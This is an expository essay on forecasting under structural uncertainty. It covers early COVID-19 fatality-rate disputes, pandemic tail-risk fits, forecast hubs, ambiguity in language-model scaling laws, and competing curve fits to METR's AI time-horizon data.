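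This ambiguity became a public dispute at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 16 March 2020, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) published projections from Imperial College London in *Report 9*. They simulated individual people meeting in households, schools, workplaces and the wider community. They assumed an $R_0$ of 2.4 and an IFR of 0.9%, and adjusted the early spread to match the deaths recorded by 14 March. They projected that if nobody took any precautions, which they considered unlikely, 81% of people in Great Britain would catch the virus and about 510,000 would die.

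Ten days later, Lourenço, Paton and colleagues at Oxford posted a very different account of the epidemic in *Fundamental principles of epidemic spread*. They fitted an SIR model to the first 15 days of British deaths, assuming that only a small part of the population was at risk of severe disease and that 14% of this group would die if infected. If the group was about 1% of the population, 36% to 40% of people in the United Kingdom had already caught the virus by 19 March, depending on $R_0$. If the group was about 0.1%, the share was 68%. All three versions closely matched the recorded deaths.

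These assumptions correspond to an IFR of 0.14% or 0.014%. With an $R_0$ of 2.25 and no precautions, the final death toll would have been about 80,000 or 8,000, compared with Imperial's 510,000.

Neither team had estimated the IFR from British deaths. Ferguson and colleagues took theirs from an analysis of Chinese cases. Lourenço and colleagues cited studies for most of their other parameters but none for the size of the vulnerable group. They presented their results as showing how much depended on this number, and called for antibody surveys to settle it. The University of Oxford's *New research stresses the urgent need for serologic testing* (2020) repeated the call. The Biomedical Scientist's *Covid response controversy* (2020) reported that Sunetra Gupta, who led the research, later described the early-arrival scenario as "equally compatible with the data". That was true of the deaths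 in March, but the evidence from China already made the Imperial assumption more plausible.

The antibody surveys clearly favoured Imperial. According to *A scaling approach to estimate the age-dependent COVID-19 infection fatality ratio*, Spain's health ministry announced in May that about 5.0% of the population had been infected. In *SARS-CoV-2 antibody prevalence in England following the first peak of the pandemic*, Ward, Atchison and colleagues (2021) analysed home tests from more than 100,000 adults in England. They found that 6.0% had antibodies by mid-July and estimated an IFR of 0.90% outside care homes.

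By then, the death count alone had ruled out the mildest Oxford scenario. England had 30,180 confirmed deaths outside care homes, but an IFR of 0.014% would have produced fewer than 8,000 even if everyone in England had caught the virus. The death count was still consistent with an IFR of 0.14%, which would have required infections in 38% of the population, and only the survey ruled that out.

Antibodies fade, and some people never develop detectable levels, so the survey probably missed some infections. But it would have had to miss about five in every six infections to bring the IFR down to 0.14%. *Dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 infection hospitalisation and infection fatality ratios* later put England's IFR at 0.67% during 2020, based on swab tests for the virus itself.

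In *The impact of host resistance on cumulative mortality*, Lourenço, Pinotti and colleagues in the Oxford group also explored whether earlier infections with other viruses had made some people resistant. Such resistance would not show up in an antibody survey, but it could stop an epidemic before most people catch the virus. But Spain still had enough susceptible people for a large second wave. The share infected rose from 5.2% in June to 9.9% in November, with more than 17,000 further deaths, according to *Retrospective methodology to estimate daily infections from deaths (REMEDID) in COVID-19*.

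### Uncertainty that remains when the fatality rate is known

A good estimate of the IFR still leaves the course of an epidemic uncertain. The Imperial code, later released as CovidSim, has 940 input parameters. To test its sensitivity, researchers replaced 19 influential ones with ranges of values and ran the code about 3,000 times for each of two lockdown scenarios. The standard deviation of the inputs averaged 20% of their mean. The standard deviation of predicted deaths was 61% of the mean under the stricter lockdown and 39% under the looser one, so the code doubled or tripled the uncertainty. Three inputs accounted for half to two-thirds of the variance in deaths: the delay between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the delay before people with symptoms isolated, and the effect of social distancing on contacts.

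*Report 9* had predicted 8,700 deaths under the stricter lockdown. The new runs averaged almost twice that and ranged up to five or six times the original figure. Actual British deaths were higher still. The looser scenario came closer but also fitted poorly, partly because the simulated epidemic started too late in both scenarios. Varying the parameters therefore did not capture the uncertainty that came from the model's structure and the choice of scenario.

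Ferguson and colleagues had not claimed that deaths in the coming months would match these scenarios. Their comparison of policies was more robust than their estimates of deaths, because the relative effectiveness of the policies changed little when the team varied $R_0$ from 2.0 to 2.6 and the IFR from 0.25% to 1.0%. A choice between policies can therefore be fairly secure even when the death toll is uncertain.

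Forecasting the peak is harder, as Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, showed by adding confinement to the SIR model. Suppose susceptible people enter confinement at a rate $q$ and leave it at a rate $p$. In the long run a share $p/(p+q)$ of them remains exposed, so the epidemic shrinks only if

$$R_0\,\frac{p}{p+q} < 1, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad q > (R_0-1)\,p.$$

If $R_0$ is 3, confinement brings infections down only if the rate $p$ at which people enter it is more than twice the rate $q$ at which they leave. Growth slows at first even below this threshold, because any confinement reduces transmission, so a flattening curve is weak evidence that a peak is coming. Near the threshold, a small error in $p$ or $q$ can turn a forecast of decline into one of continued exponential growth.

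Castro and colleagues fitted this model to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020. It matched the past well, but its 95% range included outcomes with and without a peak, and it gave only a 26% chance that confinement would produce one. Active cases peaked around 18 April, but Spain had tightened its lockdown on 30 March, so the peak does not show that the forecast was wrong.

To see whether better data would help, they repeated the exercise with simulated data that had no errors or gaps. The parameters they chose implied continued growth, but the fitted model still gave a 3% chance of control. This was much better than with real data, but the range of possible trajectories still widened quickly. With data from after the peak, the end date of the epidemic was still uncertain by about three months.

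### How often large pandemics occur

These models assume that an outbreak has already started. Estimating the chance of a future pandemic also requires a rate at which epidemics start and a distribution of how deadly they become. Two studies model deadliness with the generalised Pareto distribution, the tail formula from extreme value theory, but they measure it differently.

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, collected data on 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, 182 of which have known death tolls. They stopped at 1945 because vaccines and treatments ended many later epidemics. They measured each epidemic's intensity as deaths per year divided by world population. The fitted shape parameter $\xi$ was 1.40, which means a very heavy tail. They assumed that this distribution stays the same over time, but let the number of epidemics vary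 between 20-year periods.

The 1918–1920 influenza pandemic killed about 5.7 people per thousand per year. An epidemic that intense would recur about every 91 years at the rate of new epidemics around 1918, and every 400 years (95% interval 332 to 489) at the rate for 2000–2019. Both calculations use the same distribution of intensity, so the whole difference comes from how often epidemics start. Marani and colleagues think environmental change might triple the recent rate, which would shorten the recurrence time to 127 years.

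They also give a 38% chance of experiencing a pandemic like COVID-19 in a 100-year lifetime. This figure is for a pandemic eight times as intense as the one recorded, to allow for the deaths that lockdowns and other measures prevented. A pandemic of the recorded intensity recurs every 59 years on average, which implies a lifetime chance of about 82%.

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, analyzed the death tolls of 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. They applied the method from their work on wars, which keeps the modeled death toll below the world population. For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, they estimated $\xi$ at 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52. The estimate stayed above 1 when they altered every death toll by up to 20% or dropped as many as seven epidemics. These checks test whether the result is sensitive to errors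 in the data, but they don't test whether the formula is right.

*Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (Corral, 2020) showed that a log-normal distribution fits the same 72 epidemics well. Simulated log-normal data also reproduced the patterns that Cirillo and Taleb had taken as signs of an infinite mean. A power law was statistically adequate only for the 21 deadliest epidemics, and its estimated exponent kept changing as the threshold rose, as expected if the true distribution were log-normal.

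The published fits can be compared by the probability they assign to an epidemic that kills 770 million people, a tenth of the world population in 2020. The deadliest epidemic on record, the Black Death, killed roughly 137 million.

| Fitted tail | Chance that an epidemic with over 200,000 deaths kills at least 770 million |
|---|---|
| Log-normal (Corral) | 0.8% |
| Generalised Pareto with a cap (Cirillo and Taleb) | 1.3% |
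| Power law (Corral) | 5.8% |

Corral's two fits look very close over the recorded range but differ here by a factor of seven. Whether the mean is finite is a poor guide to the danger. The log-normal's mean is finite, but it is about 25 million deaths per epidemic, five times the recorded average. More than half of that mean comes from death tolls larger than the world population, so the log-normal needs a cap as well.

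Cirillo and Taleb do not estimate how often epidemics start, and the assumed rate affects the estimated risk almost as much as the tail does. Their list contains 25 epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths in about 2,450 years. At that rate, their fit implies that an epidemic that will kill a tenth of humanity has about a 1 in 7,500 chance of starting in any given year. But ancient records are incomplete. Seven epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, including COVID-19, have begun since 1900, and using that rate raises the chance to about 1 in 1,300. Extending the fit by Marani and colleagues to an epidemic that kills people at a rate of a tenth of humanity per year gives a yearly chance of about 1 in 3,100.

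Newer studies simulate pandemics instead of fitting a curve to past death tolls. *Global health 2050*, a 2024 report by the Lancet Commission on Investing in Health, draws on work by Nita Madhav and colleagues, who used historical and biological data to simulate tens of thousands of respiratory pandemics, from the first human infection onwards. In 2021, similar modelling by the company Metabiota put the annual chance of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 at 2.5% to 3.3%. Marani and colleagues' recurrence time of 59 years corresponds to 1.7% a year. The estimates are within a factor of two of each other, but they are for a pandemic of a size that has already occurred. Simulations can also represent a pathogen unlike any in the record, but only if the modellers assume how it would emerge and spread.

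### What forecast hubs found

The COVID-19 pandemic gave forecasters an unusual opportunity to test many models on the same outcomes. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from dozens of teams and combined them into an ensemble, usually by taking their median. Estee Cramer and colleagues reported in 2022 that the ensemble's forecasts of deaths were the most consistently accurate, although individual models sometimes beat it. Only about two-thirds of the 27 individual models they evaluated did better than a naive baseline. Katharine Sherratt and colleagues found in 2023 that a European hub's ensemble outperformed 83% of the participating models' forecasts of cases and 91% of their forecasts of deaths.

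The ensembles did worst when warning would have been most useful. Velma Lopez and colleagues evaluated forecasts of American cases one to four weeks ahead, from August 2020 to December 2021. As cases rose in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside the forecasts' 95% intervals. Combining models cancels errors in different directions, but most teams relied on the same case reports and missed the same changes in trend.

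A separate American hub asked teams to project several months ahead under agreed scenarios for vaccination, behaviour and the virus. It combined the projections with a linear pool, a weighted average of the models' probabilities that preserves their disagreement. Emily Howerton and colleagues reported in 2023 that this ensemble was more reliable than any single model while the scenarios held. The scenarios stayed close to reality for an average of 22 weeks before an unexpected variant invalidated them. Because all the teams used the same scenarios, averaging their projections could not correct for a variant that the scenarios left out.

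## Scaling laws and near-equal fits

Before training a large language model, AI developers train dozens of small ones and fit a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's error to its size, training data or computing power. They use the law to predict the large model's error and to decide how to spend their budget. Scaling laws usually fit the small models very closely, but several different laws can do so and still give different predictions for the large one.

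### The standard formula

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a low loss means a high likelihood. The most widely used scaling law is

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Here $N$ is the model's number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens it trains on. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since no model can predict text perfectly. Training takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so the formula implies how best to divide a fixed amount of computing power ("compute") between a bigger model and more data.

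To fit the five constants, researchers compare the logarithms of the predicted and observed losses for each training run. They apply the Huber loss, which squares differences below 0.001 but grows only linearly for larger ones, so that one odd run cannot dominate the fit. The fitting loss is the average over all runs. Because it can have many local minima, the original procedure started an optimizer from 4,500 combinations of constants and kept the best result.

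Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind popularised this formula in their 2022 work on the language model Chinchilla. They concluded that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, whereas Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had argued in 2020 that size should grow much faster than data. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI reconstructed the Chinchilla data from the published figures. Mlodozeniec and Frei recount in *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) that the published constants fitted the reconstructed data poorly. The confidence intervals were also implausibly narrow, because the optimizer had stopped too early. The recommended ratio of data to parameters has nevertheless held up fairly well.

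### How the floor and the exponent trade off

The floor is hard to estimate because no training run comes close to it. A law with a high floor and a steep exponent can look almost the same as one with a low floor and a shallow exponent. If developers increase size and data together, they can often use a simpler law, $L = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$, where $C$ is compute. Suppose their smallest run uses one unit of compute and their largest uses 100:

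| Compute | Low floor: $E = 1.40$, $A = 1.60$, $\alpha = 0.10$ | High floor: $E = 1.81$, $A = 1.20$, $\alpha = 0.15$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 3.010 |
| 10 | 2.671 | 2.660 |
| 100 (largest run) | 2.410 | 2.411 |
| 30,000 | 1.971 | 2.066 |
| Unlimited | 1.40 | 1.81 |

The two laws' predicted losses never differ by more than half a percent within the data. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, they differ by about 5%. The curves are so flat there that matching the loss the first law predicts for 30,000 units of compute would take about 660,000 units under the second, or 22 times as much. A loss of 1.80 takes about a million units under the first law and can't be reached with any amount of compute under the second.

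### How far near-equal fits diverge

Mlodozeniec and Frei looked for this problem in artificial and real data. For the artificial data, they generated ten training runs with 2% noise, using between $10^{17}$ and $10^{21}$ operations. The underlying curve was a power law whose exponent changes from 0.47 to 0.33 partway through. They fitted the simpler law to these runs and found two solutions with a fitting loss within 1% of the best possible. At 300 times the largest run's compute, the two solutions implied a 74.6-fold difference in the compute needed to reach the same loss. This result shows that the problem can be severe but not that it is common, because they designed the curve so that several laws would fit it well.

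The real data came from four published sets of training runs:

- **Chinchilla:** 123 runs
- **Llama 3, from Meta:** 133 runs
- **Apple's models:** 149 runs
- **Delphi, an open set of models from the Marin project:** 81 runs

For each data set, they fitted the five-constant formula from 3,125 starting points, close to the usual number. They then searched for other constants that fitted at least as well while predicting the highest or lowest loss at 300 times the largest run's compute. The compute needed to reach a target loss differed between the most extreme laws by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the data set.

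Part of this disagreement comes from poor optimization. The usual procedure's fitting loss was between 2% and 180% above the minimum, so a better optimizer would rule out some of the competing laws. The ranges generally narrowed with 32,768 starting points. However, the search for extreme laws could have missed some, so the full range of laws that fit at least as well as the usual one may be wider than reported, but not narrower.

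### Searching all the possible fits

To separate the two problems, Mlodozeniec and Frei developed a method that can prove how close a fit is to the best one. They first rewrite the formula so that raising any constant raises the predicted loss of every training run, or leaves it unchanged. For an input $x$, such as compute, with a smallest observed value $x_{\min}$, they use

$$A x^{-\alpha} = K\, r^{\log(x/x_{\min})}, \qquad K = A x_{\min}^{-\alpha}, \quad r = e^{-\alpha}.$$

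The method, called branch and bound, then works as follows:

1. Choose a "box", meaning a range of values for each constant. The lowest values in the box give the lowest prediction for every run, and the highest values give the highest.
2. Compare these predictions with the observed losses. If the box predicts between 2.6 and 2.8 for a run whose loss was 2.5, every law in the box is at least 4% too high for that run. Combining these unavoidable errors across all the runs gives a lower limit on the fitting loss anywhere in the box.
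3. Discard the box if that limit is no better than the best fit found so far. Otherwise, cut the box in half along its widest side and check both halves.
4. Stop when no remaining box could improve on the best fit by more than a chosen tolerance.

TreeFARMS uses similar reasoning to discard unfinished decision trees.

A second search finds the highest loss that any near-optimal law predicts for a larger model. It starts with the box that has the highest possible prediction, discards boxes that cannot contain a near-optimal law, and splits the others. It stops when every law in the top box fits within the tolerance plus a small margin. The highest prediction in that box is then an upper bound for all near-optimal laws. A matching search gives the lower bound, and repeating both searches at many scales produces a certified prediction envelope.

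In the artificial example, the envelope at 300 times the largest run goes from a loss of 0.120 to 0.239. Any law of the chosen form that has constants in the permitted ranges and fits within 1% of the optimum provably predicts a loss within those limits. The true loss can still be outside them, and here it is about 0.045, well below the envelope. The curve that generated the data has no floor and its exponent changes, so it was not among the laws that the method searched.

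The envelope also leaves out sampling noise. Each data point is usually the loss from a single training run, and another random seed would give slightly different losses and a different envelope. The 1% tolerance is not a statistical confidence level, so a law that fits 2% worse than the best may still be quite plausible. Each end of the artificial envelope took less than a minute to certify, but certifying envelopes for the five-constant formula at tight tolerances was beyond Mlodozeniec and Frei's computing budget, so the differences of 14 to 146 times are not certified.

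### Testing rival formulas on larger runs

Other researchers have tackled the structural uncertainty by changing the formula. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, add one exponent, $k$:

$$L(N, D) - E = \left(A N^{-\alpha} + B D^{-\beta}\right)^{k}.$$

With $k = 1$, this is the standard formula. With any other value, the benefit of more data depends on the size of the model. On the paper's own training runs, the standard formula explained 99.2% of the variation in loss inside the fitted range. But on three held-out runs with about ten times the compute of any other run, its average error was 5.2%, compared with 0.7% for the new formula. On a second data set, the two formulas had similar errors on the most distant runs, 2.5% and 2.3%.

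The extra exponent also changed the estimated floor, from 1.75 to 1.14 on the first data set and from 0.45 to 0.03 on the second. Videau and colleagues explain that the runs determine the total loss but not how much of it is permanent, because none of the runs are large enough for the loss to level off. They therefore do not conclude that the floor is nearly zero. The choice of formula also affects the recommended ratio of data to parameters, which differed about tenfold between the two formulas on the second data set at ten times the largest run's compute.

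The standard formula also does not distinguish new data from repeated data, and it cannot represent overfitting, in which a larger model does worse because it has too little data. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) proposed a formula that can do both and compared it with five others on nine data sets, holding out roughly the tenth of the runs with the most compute or the most data. Theirs had the lowest error in 16 of 18 comparisons. Within months, *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) presented a formula that did better than theirs on held-out, higher-compute runs from two collections.

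A broken scaling law allows the exponent to change. For a single input $x$ and one break, the formula is

$$y = c + a x^{-b}\left(1 + (x/x_b)^{1/s}\right)^{-s\,\Delta b}.$$

The exponent is $b$ well before the break at $x_b$ and $b + \Delta b$ well after it, and a smaller $s$ makes the change more sudden. Suppose the break is at ten times the largest run and $\Delta b$ is 1. If $s$ is 0.5, the break lowers the largest run's loss above the floor by 0.5%, which very precise measurements might detect. If $s$ is 0.1, the effect is about one part in 100 billion, so in practice no one could identify a break that sudden from runs that stop short of it.

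*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends this formula to several inputs at once, including size, data and training settings. The extended formula extrapolated best on 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. The paper compared it with three simplified versions of itself and two published formulas, neither of which came first on any task. The unified law could also extrapolate a task on which networks make no visible progress for the first few hundred training steps. But Caballero and colleagues found that, even with noiseless simulated data, the law could predict what happened after a break only if the fitted runs came close to it.

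Bayesian extrapolation gives a probability distribution over future losses instead of a single curve. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, generated 1.6 million artificial scaling curves, some with breaks and some that rise before falling again. They trained a neural network to predict the rest of each curve from its beginning, then tested it on real ones. The errors below are root mean squared differences in the logarithm, so 0.03 is roughly 3%:

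| Held-out data | Power law with a floor | Broken law | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 0.082 | 0.041 | 0.028 |
| Language tasks | 0.037 | 0.022 | 0.019 |
| Large language models | 0.055 | 0.100 | 0.027 |
| Curves that rise before falling again | 0.114 | 0.047 | 0.034 |

The broken law did worse on average than the plain power law on large language models, although that average excludes a few power-law fits that failed. Greater flexibility does not guarantee better forecasts. The Bayesian network did best on average in all four groups, but its uncertainty estimates depend on Lee and colleagues' assumption that a curve that is falling when the observations stop has no further breaks. They reasoned that almost anything could happen after an unexpected break, so allowing for one would make the forecasts too vague. This assumption is sensible for ordinary forecasting,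 but it excludes the surprises that matter most for tail risk.

### Why many forecasts still succeed

Practitioners can reply that they usually extrapolate by much less than a factor of 300, and that their forecasts often work. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* reports a good match for three held-out runs that used twice as much compute as any fitted run. Distance matters because, as Zhao and Ren (2026) explain in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, the effect of an error in the exponent grows with the logarithm of the distance from the data. If the exponent is wrong by 0.01, the predicted loss above the floor is off by 0.7% at twice the compute and by about 6% at 300 times. Uncertainty about the floor adds to this error.

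Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and successfully predicted the loss of a model with 268 million. This required careful tuning, and they could see no reliable law with only 16 combinations of training settings per size. When they repeated the fit with different samples of 128 runs, the laws agreed near the data but gave widely varying floors. Of two model designs, the one that did worse in the experiments eventually overtook the other if each had its own floor, but never did if they shared one.

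Some forecasts for runs much larger than those used for fitting succeed too. According to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a forecast registered before the largest Delphi run predicted its final loss to within 0.2%, using about 300 times less compute than the run itself. Delphi is also one of the four data sets on which Mlodozeniec and Frei found widely diverging fits. Its developers evidently chose a good law from among the many that fit, and registering the forecast in advance ruled out hindsight. This is good evidence that careful work can make loss predictable at much larger scales when nothing important changes. It is weaker evidence about sudden breaks, because the forecast's success shows only that no important break occurred in that run.

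### From loss to dangerous abilities

Even a perfect forecast of loss would leave much of the safety question unanswered, because loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in a million depends on a dangerous skill, and a larger model's loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 1. The overall loss falls by only 0.000004. If the overall loss is about 2, that drop is a thousandth of the error in the Delphi forecast, which was an excellent forecast.

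Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on the same data have similar abilities whenever they have the same loss, even if their sizes and designs differ. Once one model has reached a given loss, a developer can therefore learn which abilities go with it. A developer cannot learn this way which abilities will appear at a loss that no model has reached, and the relationship breaks down if the training data change. The Delphi developers also forecast scores on tests of general knowledge, programming and mathematics. However, Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier finding that, across a wider range of tasks, as few as 39% improve predictably.

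In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described some abilities as "emergent", because they were absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose a task has 20 independent steps and a model gets credit only if it completes all of them:

| Success rate on each step | Success rate on the whole task |
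|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Steady progress on the steps of a task looks like a sudden jump when only the whole task is scored. Giving credit for each step would reveal the progress earlier. Lourie and colleagues conclude from later studies that better scoring removes only some of the irregularity.

For dangerous abilities, the all-or-nothing score is often the relevant one, since a cyberattack that fails at its last step may do little harm. Schaeffer's argument is a reason to measure the steps, but the jump in danger is still real. At a success rate of 50% per step, the model in the example would complete the whole task about once in a million attempts, so a test of a thousand attempts would almost certainly include no successes. Testing the steps separately would give much earlier warning, provided the assessor knows which steps are necessary and how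 failures at different steps are related.

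## Forecasting AI ability from past trends

Scaling laws predict an AI model's loss, but governments and companies mostly want to know when AI systems will be able to do particular kinds of work. Much of the evidence on this comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR's measurements of past systems lie close to an exponential trend. Several other curves fit the measurements about as well, but the curves reach the same milestones years apart, if they reach them at all.

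### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times that successful attempts took. AI systems then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each, and METR fits a logistic curve that relates each system's chance of success $p$ to task length $t$:

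$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t.$$

The 50% time horizon is the task length at which $p$ is one half, so $h = 2^{\alpha/\beta}$. It measures the difficulty of tasks the system can do, and the system usually works several times faster than a person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

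METR then fits a straight line to $\log h$ against release date, which assumes exponential growth. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or roughly tripled each year, and that growth might have sped up since 2024. After METR enlarged the set of tasks, *METR Time Horizons* (2026) put the recent pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

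METR's estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than its estimates of individual models' time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (November 2026), ErnestScribbler allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to better engineers, a bias that remained untested.

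The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced the straight line in $\log_2 t$ with a flexible curve and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But nobody knows whether difficulty is similarly flat over some range of tasks that take people months, and a forecast that extends to such tasks has to assume something about this.

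### Four curves with nearly the same fit

The essay *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a Bayesian version of the method that examiners use to score school tests. In this model, each AI system has an ability, and each task has a difficulty that rises with the logarithm of the time a human needs to do it but varies between tasks of the same length. The analyst then fitted four curves relating ability to release date, including a linear and a quadratic one. Because ability is on a logarithmic scale, the linear curve means exponential growth in the time horizon, and the quadratic curve means superexponential (faster than exponential) growth.

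The total leave-one-out log scores of the four curves differed by at most about six points, and their calibration was nearly identical. Their forecasts were much further apart:

| Curve for ability | Average date for one-month tasks (95% interval) | Average date for 125-year tasks (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
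| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

A 125-year task is 1,500 times as long as a one-month task, which is 10.6 doublings. Those doublings take almost four years on the linear curve, where task length doubles every 4.3 months, and about two years on the quadratic. The analyst also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date. The estimate of that date barely moved from the one assumed at the start, so the data contain almost no information about it. All the intervals are too narrow, because the analysis treats the human times as exact.

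One of the METR staff who replied in the comments pointed out that the reanalysis left out the systems released from 2019 onwards that METR had measured only on its first set of tasks. They guessed that a linear curve and a slightly superexponential power law would fit the whole period best. When the analyst added the missing systems, the gap between the scores shrank to about three points. No smooth curve fit the full record well, because growth changes pace around the time of the first systems trained to reason step by step. Leaving out the early data is defensible if the pace did change then, but it removes most of the evidence on how often such changes happen.

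The other dispute was about the 80% horizon. The essay said METR had overstated it about tenfold by ignoring how much difficulty varies between tasks of equal length. METR staff replied that their curve already accounts for much of this variation, because they fit it to all the tasks of each length. For the last system in the data, METR's figure was 42 minutes, while the reanalysis gave about 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty and 5 minutes for one picked at random. The analyst accepted that METR's figure did not describe average tasks, but doubted that it described random ones either. A statistician who works with METR traced part of the gap to tasks whose human completion times were guesses. Only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had a measured time.

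### Comparing fits on one scale

Some analysts have found one curve to be a clear winner, and in at least one case the reason was an error in the comparison. In 2025 an online analysis reported that a hyperbola fitted METR's data much better than an exponential. The hyperbola was

$$h = \frac{A}{(t_1 - t)^q},$$

which becomes infinite at the date $t_1$. The total squared error was 0.21 for the hyperbola and 1.29 for the exponential.

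A second analyst read the code and found that the first had fitted the two curves differently. The first analyst had fitted the hyperbola by minimising squared errors in the horizon itself, but the exponential by minimising squared errors in the horizon's logarithm. Comparing the curves by their errors in the horizon therefore gave the hyperbola an advantage. When the second analyst fitted both curves to the horizon, the exponential's error fell to 0.11, about half the hyperbola's. The exponential also did better when both were fitted to the logarithm. The first analyst agreed and corrected the post.

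The scale matters because the horizons cover a wide range. Missing a 160-minute horizon by 20% adds 1,600 times as much squared error as missing a 4-minute horizon by 20%, so a fit on the raw scale depends almost entirely on the latest few systems. METR's measurement errors are roughly proportional to the horizon, typically a factor of two in each direction, which is a good reason to prefer the logarithm. Even on one scale, forecasts also depend on the choice of curve. The second analyst found that a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) and a double exponential looked as good as the plain exponential but gave very different forecasts.

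### A plateau that did not arrive

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of 15 leading systems, the latest from November 2025. The curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025. The machine-learning conference ICML accepted the work as a position paper, *Position* (2026), in which they call for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

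The mean squared error was 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues fitted the sigmoid to the horizon itself, while METR fitted the exponential to its logarithm, so this comparison has the same flaw as the one with the hyperbola. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was unfair and said they wanted to expose the fragility of exponential forecasts, without offering a rigorous forecast of their own.

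They also argued from mechanism. They treated ability as the product of two technologies, the basic language model and the training that teaches it to reason, and assumed that each follows a sigmoid. When one technology slows, the next can keep the total growing, so a series of plateaus looks exponential until no new breakthrough comes. In their fit, progress on basic models passed its inflection point in November 2024, and progress on reasoning would do so in June 2026. This version stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off.

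A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The best systems of mid-2025 had horizons of a little under two hours, so the simple sigmoid implied a ceiling of three or four hours. Later that February, METR published an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Even the lower end of the estimate's 95% interval, 5.3 hours, was above that ceiling. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* put the forecast first in a list of premature sigmoids, ahead of repeated official forecasts that the growth of solar power would level off.

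The failure rules out that sigmoid but not a later one. Suppose the horizon follows

$$h(t) = \frac{K}{1 + 2^{-(t-t_0)/T}},$$

where $K$ is the ceiling, $t_0$ the date of the inflection and $T$ the early doubling time. Long before $t_0$ this is almost exactly the exponential $K\,2^{(t-t_0)/T}$. A higher ceiling with a later inflection gives the same early curve, just as more infections with a lower fatality rate gave the same early deaths from COVID-19. With a doubling time of four months:

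| Time left until the inflection | Shortfall from the exponential today | Ceiling as a multiple of today's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 2 |
| 4 months | 33% | 3 |
| 1 year | 11% | 9 |
| 2 years | 1.5% | 65 |

Individual time-horizon estimates are uncertain by a factor of two or more, so current data could fail to show a plateau that begins within a year. METR cites the resulting instability as a reason not to fit sigmoids, but it is equally a reason not to treat a good exponential fit as evidence that no plateau is coming.

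Astral Codex Ten suggests that people who do not understand what drives a trend should, by default, expect it to last about as long again as it already has. For a trend that began seven years ago, this rule gives a 22% chance that it ends within two years. But the estimate depends on when the trend began. If the faster growth since 2024 counts as a new trend, two years old, the same rule gives a 50% chance.

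### How quickly the doublings speed up

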